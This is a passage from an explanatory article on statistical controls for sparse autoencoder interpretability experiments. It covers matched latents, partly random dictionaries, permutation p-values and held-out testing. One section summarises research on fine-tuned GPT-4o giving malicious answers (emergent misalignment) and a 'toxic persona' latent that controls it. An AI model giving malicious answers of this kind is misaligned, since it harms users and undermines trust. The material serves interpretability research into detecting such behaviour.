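Suppose ablating the "French" latent lowers accuracy by 8 points on French text and 2 points on English, while ablating a matched latent lowers it by 5 and 2. For the tested latent, the drop is 6 points larger on French than on English. For the matched latent, it is 3 points larger, perhaps because the model's predictions are less certain on French text. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 3 points specific to the tested latent. The Pythia study's ablation test also combines these two comparisons.

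### What matching can hide or miss

Matching controls more strictly on position makes them more likely to share the tested latent's concept. For example, the latents that fire on the same French tokens as a "French" latent may include one for French verb endings and one for Romance languages. Ablating either could also damage the model's French, which would make the original latent look unspecific. Researchers can reduce this risk by reading the text on which each control fires and excluding controls whose decoder directions closely resemble the tested latent's. A latent for legal language that fires on the same French contract is a more useful control than one for French verb endings.

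Matched latents can also differ in how often they fire together. Suppose nine tested latents are all active on the same 90% of prompts, so ablating them removes all nine on those prompts. If nine control latents are each active on 90% of prompts but fire independently, all nine are active together on only 39%. If the model performs well without seven or eight latents but not without nine, it would do much worse in the tested condition, even though every latent has a perfect match. Using control latents that also fire together would fix this, and one way to find them is to select a set in the same way for another task. Ablating latents one at a time avoids the problem but can miss an effect when another latent carries the same information.

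Researchers can match controls only on traits they have thought of, and an unmatched trait can account for a large part of an effect. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested latents chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false statements. At the last token of the prompt, these latents changed the margin by 1.76 on average, about seven times as much as the random active latents. But the typical HalluSAE latent was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the typical random one. The larger effect could come from what the HalluSAE latents represent or from the general role of latents that are active most of the time. The HalluSAE latents did not correct detectably more wrong answers than the random ones.

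Cho and colleagues checked one such trait directly. They had selected the single-word latents for their main ablation tests by looking for decoder directions similar to the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word when it enters the model. Perhaps removing anything in that direction lowers the word's score, whichever latent it comes from. They therefore compared the tested latents with the five other latents whose directions were most similar to the same embedding, and measured the average change in the word's score:

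| Model and layer | Single-word latents | Controls with the most similar directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | −0.140 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 |
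| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 |

The single-word latents did significantly more damage in every case except layer 6 of Gemma, but on Llama the new controls did between 35% and 69% as much damage as the single-word latents. Controls matched only on activation size had almost no effect on Llama, so tests with them had not shown that the direction mattered this much.

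Even these controls were not closely matched. The median gap in cosine similarity to the embedding was 0.18 on Gemma and 0.51 on Llama, because the dictionaries contained hardly any other latents so closely aligned with a word's embedding. Controls with a smaller gap might have done still more damage. But a latent that points almost exactly along the embedding of "Manhattan" may well represent Manhattan, in which case it is no longer a negative control.

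## Comparing a trained dictionary with a random one

To test whether training an SAE achieved anything, researchers compare the whole SAE with one whose directions or firing patterns are random. A matched latent can't serve as this control because it comes from the same SAE as the latent under test. The usual evidence that training found meaningful directions is a high benchmark score, but if a partly random SAE scores just as well, the score isn't evidence for that claim.

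### Three partly random SAEs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) proposes three baselines. Each is trained on the same data and with the same settings as an ordinary SAE, but with one part held at or near its random starting values.

| Baseline | Held random | Still learned | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions dᵢ | Encoder | The score doesn't require learned directions |
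| Frozen encoder | Encoder vectors wᵢ | Firing thresholds and decoder | The score doesn't require learned firing patterns |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each dᵢ keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction | Encoder, and dᵢ within that limit | The score doesn't require directions to move far from a random start |

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent doesn't have to point exactly at a feature to be useful. If f is the feature's direction and d⁰ is a starting direction perpendicular to it, the limit allows

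dᵢ = 0.8d⁰ + 0.6f

This latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, about 29 times the typical value for a random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations. The sum of several such latents can be even closer to the feature. If ten of them fire equally, their feature parts add up to 6, while their random parts partly cancel and add up to about 2.5, so the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the feature.

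### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each sample from about 20 of them. To match the data, the SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent in the BatchTopK SAE.

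In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE could reconstruct much of the data without finding the rest.

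The features in this experiment occur independently of one another, unlike those in a language model. Of the same four designs, TopK again matched the true features best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, which has correlated features. However, TopK had no such advantage over its frozen versions on real activations.

### Reconstruction, descriptions and probing

The main experiments on real activations used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token. Very few latents were dead (0.1% in the trained SAE and at most 1% in the fully frozen ones), so dead latents can't explain the differences. These are the BatchTopK results, averaged over three training runs:

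| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Probing accuracy, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 85% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 66% | 72% |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 69% | 80% |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 64% | 73% |

Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions in this table from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, which favors directions along which the activations vary most. When the directions were uniformly random instead, the variance explained fell to 43%.

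Even 43% may seem high for random directions, but a short calculation gives almost the same figure. For any activation x, take the 160 of the 73,728 random directions that match it best. Each has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with x, but their squared cosines add up to S ≈ 0.69. Now set

zᵢ = (dᵢ · x)/(1 + S)

The components of these directions along x add up, while the other components mostly point in unrelated directions. The reconstruction explains S/(1 + S), or about 41%, of the squared length of x. This encoder is the transpose of the random decoder, scaled down, so it has learned nothing about the model.

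To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 200 latents based on the texts that activated it most. Another model then used the description to predict which of 100 sequences activated the latent. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would score 0.50. The trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

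Sparse probing picks the latent whose activation best distinguishes a concept, such as a language or profession, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that latent. With a frozen encoder, accuracy was 64%, compared with 72% for the trained SAE and 50% for guessing. Random firing patterns therefore gave more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, probably because at least one of the 73,728 random latents is likely to correlate with almost any given concept.

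Both tests depend only on when a latent fires, not on its decoder direction. The two decoder baselines have trained encoders, so their good scores are weak evidence about whether learned decoder directions are meaningful. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for these tests, and it did clearly worse than the trained SAE.

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The paper's abstract makes the baselines look stronger by comparing the trained SAE with different baselines on different tasks. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and the causal editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder.

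### Causal editing

The causal-editing test is the most relevant to ablation and steering because it changes the model's activations. It uses RAVEL, a benchmark of whether one can change a single fact about an entity without changing others. To make a model place Paris in Japan, the test works as follows:

1. Encode the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
2. Train a mask that selects which latents to transfer for the attribute "country".
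3. Replace the selected latents' values for Paris with those for Tokyo, decode the result, and run the rest of the model.
4. Measure how often the country changes (cause) and how often other attributes, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same (isolation).

The final score is the average of cause and isolation. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of 0.5, so scores near 0.5 mean that the editing hardly works. These are the BatchTopK results:

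| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.554 | 0.493 | 0.491 |

On Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, even the trained SAE scored barely above 0.5, the score for doing nothing, so its near-ties with the frozen SAEs there provide almost no information about learned directions. On Gemma's layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5, the SAE with a frozen encoder 0.14 and the one with a frozen decoder only 0.05. The frozen decoder therefore reproduced about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement, although Korznikov and colleagues call the frozen SAEs competitive.

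Across both models and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better at editing than the fully frozen baselines in 20 of 24 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on Gemma's layer 19. The trained SAE was not significantly better than the soft-frozen decoder in any of their six comparisons, though three training runs per SAE are too few to show that the two are equal.

The case for a tie therefore rests on the soft-frozen decoder, whose score depends on how far its directions can move. Raising the minimum cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. When the directions were again drawn uniformly at random but kept fixed, the score was 0.562. Even at 0.95, a direction can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.31 with a feature, so small movements may be enough to learn something useful.

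Poor reconstruction may also partly explain why the fully frozen SAEs did worse, because the test, as described, doesn't add the reconstruction error back. One frozen-encoder SAE that explained only 11% of the variance scored 0.400, which is worse than the score with no intervention.

### What a tie leaves open

A partly random SAE can do well at editing because the mask moves many latents at once. If mᵢ is 1 for the selected latents and 0 for the others, and zᵢ′ is latent i's value for Tokyo, the edit is

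Δx = Σ mᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

Even if no single dᵢ represents a country, the sum can point close to the direction that does. The encoder learns which fixed directions to combine for each activation, and the mask learns which of them to transfer. When the encoder is frozen instead, the decoder learns what to add whenever a given random pattern fires.

A tie on this test therefore shows that the score doesn't distinguish a dictionary of meaningful latents from one whose latents only work in groups. Some latents in the trained SAE could still be meaningful. Two SAEs could also have the same average score even if one has a few excellent latents and many useless ones, while the other has only mediocre ones.

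Steering with one latent at a time would be a stricter comparison. Steering with a single latent from an SAE with a frozen decoder is the same as steering with a random direction. In the persona study, carefully selected latents had more coherent effects than random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also suggest that ordinary SAEs may learn mostly by making small adjustments to random directions. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting values. After 10%, the cosine similarities between the decoder directions and their starting values were concentrated near 0.8. The paper doesn't report how far the directions had moved by the end of training.

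In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features when they differed only in their random starting weights. The starting weights evidently have a large effect on which features an SAE learns. But two purely random dictionaries of that size would share essentially no directions, so training must have led both SAEs to some of the same ones.

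### SAEs trained on random networks

Randomizing the language model instead of the SAE tests a different claim, that a high interpretability score means the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained network with four alternatives:

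- the network at its original initialization, before any training
- a network with all its weights replaced by random ones of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings
- the trained network with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word has a different vector every time it appears

The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, with 32 active per token, and were trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe each one. The same model then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent.

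In the largest model, the scores for the randomized networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained and randomized scores were further apart in the smallest model, which may help explain why Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

At every depth, latents from randomized networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, such as "trainers", "tasks" or "Stark". In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only the trained network had latents that both fired on many different tokens and matched their descriptions well.

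An SAE trained on a random network can learn single-token latents because the network still gives each token a consistent representation. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with an input that is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, the same sparse sum with new directions, which an SAE can find even though the network has learned nothing. Their toy experiments also suggest that random nonlinear layers can make activations easier to describe sparsely, but Heap and colleagues don't determine which effect matters more.

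A forum comment in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarizes replies from interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks. According to the comment, the results are valid, but the automated scoring method partly explains them. One of the paper's checks supports this explanation. On the 1-billion-parameter model, very small SAEs with four active latents had interpretability scores similar to those of the standard SAEs, although their reconstructions were clearly worse. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores don't show SAEs finding anything extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra there.

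This control can't replace random directions or matched latents in a causal test, because a randomized network predicts text so badly that it has no useful behavior to edit. Heap and colleagues note that even the usual measure of how much an SAE's reconstruction harms predictions makes sense only for the trained network.

### A case where the trained dictionary did better

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used an existing SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find concepts in descriptions of clinical trials and predict the trials' outcomes. As a control, Shen replaced the SAE's 65,536 encoder vectors with the same number of random directions. With both the trained and random encoders, Shen kept the 24 largest activations at each token. Unlike the frozen baselines, this random dictionary had no trained parts.

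One test used 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, that experts had marked in the eligibility criteria of 1,000 trials. Shen picked the best latent for each attribute on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. In another test, a language model named each of the 162 latents or directions most useful for predicting whether a trial would be completed. A second model then tried to use each name to identify the passages that activated that latent or direction.

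| Measure | SAE | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes detected with F1 above 0.5 | 58 of 167 | 19 of 167 |
| Names that passed, strongest activations only | 46% | 20% |
| Names that passed, weak activations included | 25% | 4% |
| Balanced accuracy at predicting completion | 64.8% | 62.9% |

The trained dictionary was much better than the random one at isolating and naming individual concepts, but not detectably better at predicting completion, since the margin of error for the difference includes zero. When predicting the number of participants, the trained dictionary had an average error of 363 people using 107 latents. The random dictionary had an average error of 379 people using 107 directions, and 361 using 408. The random dictionary seems to contain much of the same information, but spread over more directions that are harder to describe.

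Shen drew only one random dictionary and did not subtract the mean activation before applying it. A large mean would make the same random directions fire on almost every input, as it does in an untrained SAE, and Shen found that the random directions were active on almost any text. Subtracting the mean would make the control fairer and might narrow the gap between the trained and random dictionaries.

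## How much a passed control shows

Beating a control is informative only if the control had a real chance of matching the result. For example, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the study of Pythia models, tested the same method of labelling latents with an easy check and a much harder one.

### A test that rejected every null

The study trained four TopK SAEs, two on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and two on one with 410 million. It used 60% of its text to train the SAEs, 20% to label the latents and 20% to test them by ablation, so it never tested a latent on text used to label it.

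Each label was a next token C, which the study chose by its enrichment:

enrichment = P(C | latent fires)/P(C)

If "York" is the next token 1 time in 10,000 overall but 1 time in 100 when the latent fires, the enrichment is 100. Latents with an enrichment above 4 passed. To check that the test could reject meaningless candidates, the study also scored four nulls per SAE:

- a random direction
- the decoder direction of the most enriched latent, with its entries shuffled
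- the same decoder direction, unshuffled, with random noise added
- a near-dead latent, the one with the lowest firing rate above zero

All 16 nulls failed, with scores of at most 1.2, but most of them probably couldn't have passed. By Bayes' rule, the enrichment score also equals P(latent fires | C)/P(latent fires), so it can never exceed 1/P(latent fires). Three of the four kinds of null were bare directions, which the study counted as firing wherever the activation had a positive component along them. Unless the activations have a large mean, a random direction fires on about half of all tokens, so its score can't exceed about 2. The noisy copies had a cosine similarity of about 0.86 with the original directions, yet they scored about 1, compared with 137 to 187 for the originals. The paper itself acknowledges that these nulls test little.

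### The same latents under ablation

The harder check used the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE. The study ablated each one and computed a specificity score:

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other)/SE

Here ΔL_C is the increase in the model's prediction loss where C is the next token, ΔL_other is the increase everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. If ablating the "York" latent raises the loss by 0.30 before "York" and by 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, then S is 2.5. A latent passed if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Without the second condition, a latent could pass if removing it improved predictions everywhere but improved them less before "York".

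The study ran the same test on up to three matched controls per latent. It also ran positive controls, in which it ablated the direction that most directly raises the model's score for C.

| SAE | Latents tested | Passed | Matched controls passed | Positive controls detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
| 160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| 410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
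| 410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% |
| All four | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | |

So a method that had rejected every null gave labels that ablation supported less than half of the time.

The 0.5% figure slightly understates how often controls passed, because the study counted a latent's controls as passing only if a majority of them did. With one control per latent, the rate was 2%, which is close to chance, since a normally distributed score exceeds 1.96 about 2.5% of the time. The gap between 2% and 45% is still far too large to be a coincidence.

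The 45% is less certain. It leaves out 191 of the 600 selected latents because their concepts were too rare in the test text, and another 4 because they had no suitable control. Counting the 191 as failures lowers the pass rate to 31%. Most of them (118) shared a single concept, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from one article. The study also changed how it defined concepts, ablated latents and matched controls, among other things, after a first result of 46% for the tested latents and 7% for the controls. The gap was large both times, so the revisions did not create it, but they may have helped lower the rate for the controls.

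### What the failures mean

The positive controls help estimate how many of the failures were real effects that the test missed. On the 160M model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the latents. If real effects were as easy to detect as the positive controls, about 0.40/0.90, or 44%, of the latents would have a real effect. The true share could be higher, because an ordinary latent's effect is probably harder to detect. The study built the positive controls from directions with an unusually direct effect on the concept.

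The positive controls were unreliable on the 410M model. In layer 8, 93% of them harmed predictions of the concept less than predictions elsewhere, possibly because the gradient only estimates the effect of adding a direction, whereas ablation removes whatever component is already there. If that component is negative, removing it improves predictions of the concept. The test could still detect effects in layer 8, since 42% of the real latents passed it, but the study has no estimate of how many latents it missed.

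Of the 222 latents that failed the ablation test, 100 passed an activation test, which switched them on where they were normally silent. Adding them to the 183 that passed ablation raises the share with some support to 70%. That figure has no baseline, because the study ran no matched controls for the activation test. A latent for "Jersey" might also make "York" more likely when switched on, since both often follow "New". Accepting a latent that passes either test also gives every latent two chances to pass by luck.

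### How many controls are enough

Suppose a researcher compares a latent with K controls and the latent has the largest effect. If it were no different from the controls, each of the K + 1 candidates would be equally likely to come first, so this would happen with a probability of 1/(K + 1). If b controls have an effect at least as large as the latent's, the permutation p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(K + 1)

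| Controls | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0.020 |
| 99 | 0.010 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

With 5 controls, no effect, however large, can bring the p-value down to the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20, the latent's effect has to be larger than every control's, because a single control with an equal or larger effect raises the p-value to 0.095. With 50, one control can have a larger effect and the p-value can still be 0.039.

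Counting outputs instead of control sets can make the p-value much too small. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered a model with three latents at once and found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs. Five other sets of three latents, with the same combined length, produced none in 360 outputs. If all 432 outputs were independent, the chance of all seven falling in the tested group would be about 3 in a million. But this calculation only compares the tested set with those particular five. To test whether the set is unusual among sets of latents, there are only five controls, and the p-value is 0.17. The outputs also weren't independent, since four of the seven with placeholder text came from a single prompt.

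The result is still suggestive. General damage is unlikely to explain the placeholders, because the control sets produced more degenerate text than the tested set (8–54% of outputs compared with 4%). The study had 71 eligible latents, enough for up to 23 separate sets, although its limits on length and similarity may have ruled out some of those sets.

A researcher with few controls can instead assume that the control effects follow a normal distribution. With five controls, the tested effect then has to be about 2.3 control standard deviations above the control average to reach a one-sided p-value of 0.05. This wouldn't have worked for the placeholder text, because all five controls scored exactly zero, so their standard deviation was zero.

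Studies use so few controls mainly because each new steering control requires generating and scoring new text. Khan and colleagues could run 1,000 shuffles when testing whether a latent's geometry predicts how well it steers, because each shuffle only reassigned numbers they already had.

For ablation, gradients offer a cheaper option. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, estimate the effect of an edit Δ on an output F as

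effect ≈ average of Δ · ∇F over prompts

where ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. One backward pass per prompt gives ∇F, and each additional latent then costs little more than a dot product, so a researcher could estimate the effects of thousands of controls. Among ablations that had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases. It is accurate only for small edits, so the researcher should still run the real ablation for the tested latent and the controls that come closest to it.

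Checking an ordinary test at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 also raises the false-positive rate, from 5% to about 14%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence intervals for intervention experiments that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results, even if the researcher chooses later interventions based on earlier results.

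### Latents that won a search

Researchers usually screen many latents. If they screen 1,000 that have no effect and accept every one with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass. Dividing the threshold by 1,000 prevents this, but a permutation test then needs 19,999 controls per latent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted latents, usually to 5% or 10%.

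Such corrections apply only to the quantity the researcher tested. Guo and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to select latents whose activations were associated with a model's answers. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing the answer. They picked this example after seeing their results, but they found the same problem more generally. On held-out prompts, sets of latents chosen by their estimated intervention effect had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation.

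Even without measurement error, a latent chosen because it had the largest effect in a search can't be fairly compared with a control picked at random. If the effects of 1,000 latents follow a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so it would be larger than the effect of almost any single random latent, whether or not the chosen latent's label is right. The controls therefore have to go through the same search. For example, the researcher can screen 1,000 random directions and compare the largest effect among them with that of the chosen latent.

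*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this idea when selecting latents, using a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs. The method creates an artificial copy of each latent's activations that preserves the correlations between latents but has no link of its own to the outcome. It then compares how strongly each original and its copy predict the outcome. The number of copies that score higher than their originals by a given margin estimates how many originals score higher than their copies by that margin through chance. This controls false positives only for association with the outcome, so the selected latents still need a causal test.

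### A search through 1,000 latents

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran a large search of this kind at OpenAI. They studied why GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, rank the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation increased, and keep the top 1,000.
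2. Steer the original model with each of these at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, and choose the highest that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Keep the 10 latents that control misalignment most strongly.

A search that keeps the top 40 always returns 40 latents, even if none of them has a real effect. The main misalignment scores also come from the same 44 prompts as the search, so they probably overstate the effects somewhat. The search as described includes no random directions or randomly chosen latents.

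The paper has other evidence, though. The limit on incoherence rules out broken text as the reason the answers looked misaligned. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the four strongest latents were still in the top 100, though two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. Steering with the strongest latent, which they call the "toxic persona", also made the model better at predicting every set of bad advice and worse at predicting almost every set of good advice.

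Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the toxic persona latent. It is less clear how unusual the ten latents are, which one could test by putting 1,000 randomly chosen live latents through steps 2 to 4. If the best ten of those produced as much misalignment as the original ten, the toxic persona latent could still cause misalignment, but the ranking in step 1 would have contributed little to finding it.

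### Checking the winners on new data

Testing on held-out prompts removes the advantage a latent gets from chance properties of the prompts used to find it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* shows how persistent the effects of such properties can be. The study paired latents from SAEs trained on the same vision model from different random starts, and tested whether ablating either latent in a pair changed the model's output in the same way. It also predicted each outcome with a rule that required little compute. For eight pairs, the rule and the test disagreed in the same direction on both halves of two image sets, but only one of those disagreements remained on a third set.

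Testing a latent on new prompts does not show whether its effect is specific to the concept in its label. For example, a latent that makes the model switch languages will also do so on held-out prompts, even if a researcher has wrongly labeled it "French".

### Real effects that a test misses

A latent can also have a real role but look no different from its controls. Suppose a model writes French whenever at least one of two latents is active. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both stops the French. A researcher who tests latents one at a time would dismiss both. Testing every pair would take too many runs, since 64 active latents form 2,016 pairs. It makes more sense to group latents that fire on the same tokens and ablate each group together.

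Redundancy might explain some of the 100 Pythia latents that failed under ablation but passed when switched on. Without matched controls for the switching-on test, one can't tell how many it explains.

An SAE may also split one concept across several latents, so that ablating one removes only part of it. The vision study tested whether such splitting explained why a latent's counterpart in the second SAE sometimes failed to reproduce its effect. Using a fitted combination of all the second SAE's latents instead raised the number of successes only slightly, from 304 to 345 of 2,560 pairs in one setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in another. Splitting therefore explained few of the failures there.

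Using too few prompts can also hide an effect. Suppose ablating a latent lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%, and ablating a control leaves it at 80%. With 100 separate prompts in each condition, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 points, so the 2-point effect can't be distinguished from noise. Detecting it four times out of five would take more than 6,000 prompts per condition. Using the same prompts in both conditions reduces this number, often substantially.

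Bugs can produce false negatives too. Bal's first steering code always pushed in the positive direction, even when the matched latent pointed the opposite way from the feature. On a small model where the effect should have been positive, the code measured exactly zero. Bal found the error only because the correct answer was known in advance, which is what a positive control provides.

A positive control should be about as strong as the effect the researcher hopes to find. If the control stops the model from producing French at all, detecting that effect is little evidence that the test could detect a latent that makes French 5% less likely.

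### A worked design

Suppose a researcher screens 1,000 latents on 200 prompts and picks one as a "French" latent. Before going further, the researcher fixes the layer, the steering strength, the outcome (the share of continuations in French) and the number of controls, and sets aside new prompts. The ablation experiment uses French prompts and might turn out like this:

| Ablation | Continuations in French | Rival explanation it addresses |
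|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | |
| Sham | 94% | Reconstruction error or a bug caused the change |
| 99 matched active latents | 91% on average, lowest 82% | Removing any active latent has this effect |
| "French" latent | 60% | |
| Positive control | 50% | The test can't detect an effect of this size |

The sham passes the activation through the SAE without changing any latent. To find the matched latents, the researcher runs the same kind of search for 99 other topics, such as tax law or football. From each search, the researcher takes the best latent that also fires on the French prompts and resembles the tested one in firing rate and edit size. The researcher leaves out latents for closely related languages because they may share the tested latent's role. The positive control removes part of the average difference between activations on French and English text. The researcher uses separate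 prompts to choose how much to remove, aiming for a moderate effect.

None of the 99 controls matches the "French" latent, so the p-value is 0.01. Reconstruction error accounts for 1 of the 35 points lost. Removing an ordinary active latent accounts for about 3 more.

The steering experiment uses English prompts:

| Direction added | Continuations in French | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
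| None | 0% | |
| 99 random vectors of the same length | highest 1% | Any push this long produces French |
| The 99 matched latents' directions, same length | highest 12% | Any learned direction produces French |
| "French" latent | 55% | |
| Positive control | 70% | Steering at this layer can't produce French |

In both experiments, the held-out prompts test another possible explanation, that the search selected the latent because of chance properties of the original 200 prompts.

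With these results, the researcher can say that the latent contributes to French output and that its direction can produce French. If some of the matched directions had instead produced French in 50% of continuations, the latent might only make the model leave English, and the researcher should count other languages too. If ablating the latent left French at 94% while the positive control still lowered it to 50%, the model wouldn't need this latent to produce French, and the next step would be to ablate it together with latents that fire on the same tokens. If the positive control also left French at 94%, the ablation experiment couldn't show whether the latent contributes to French output.
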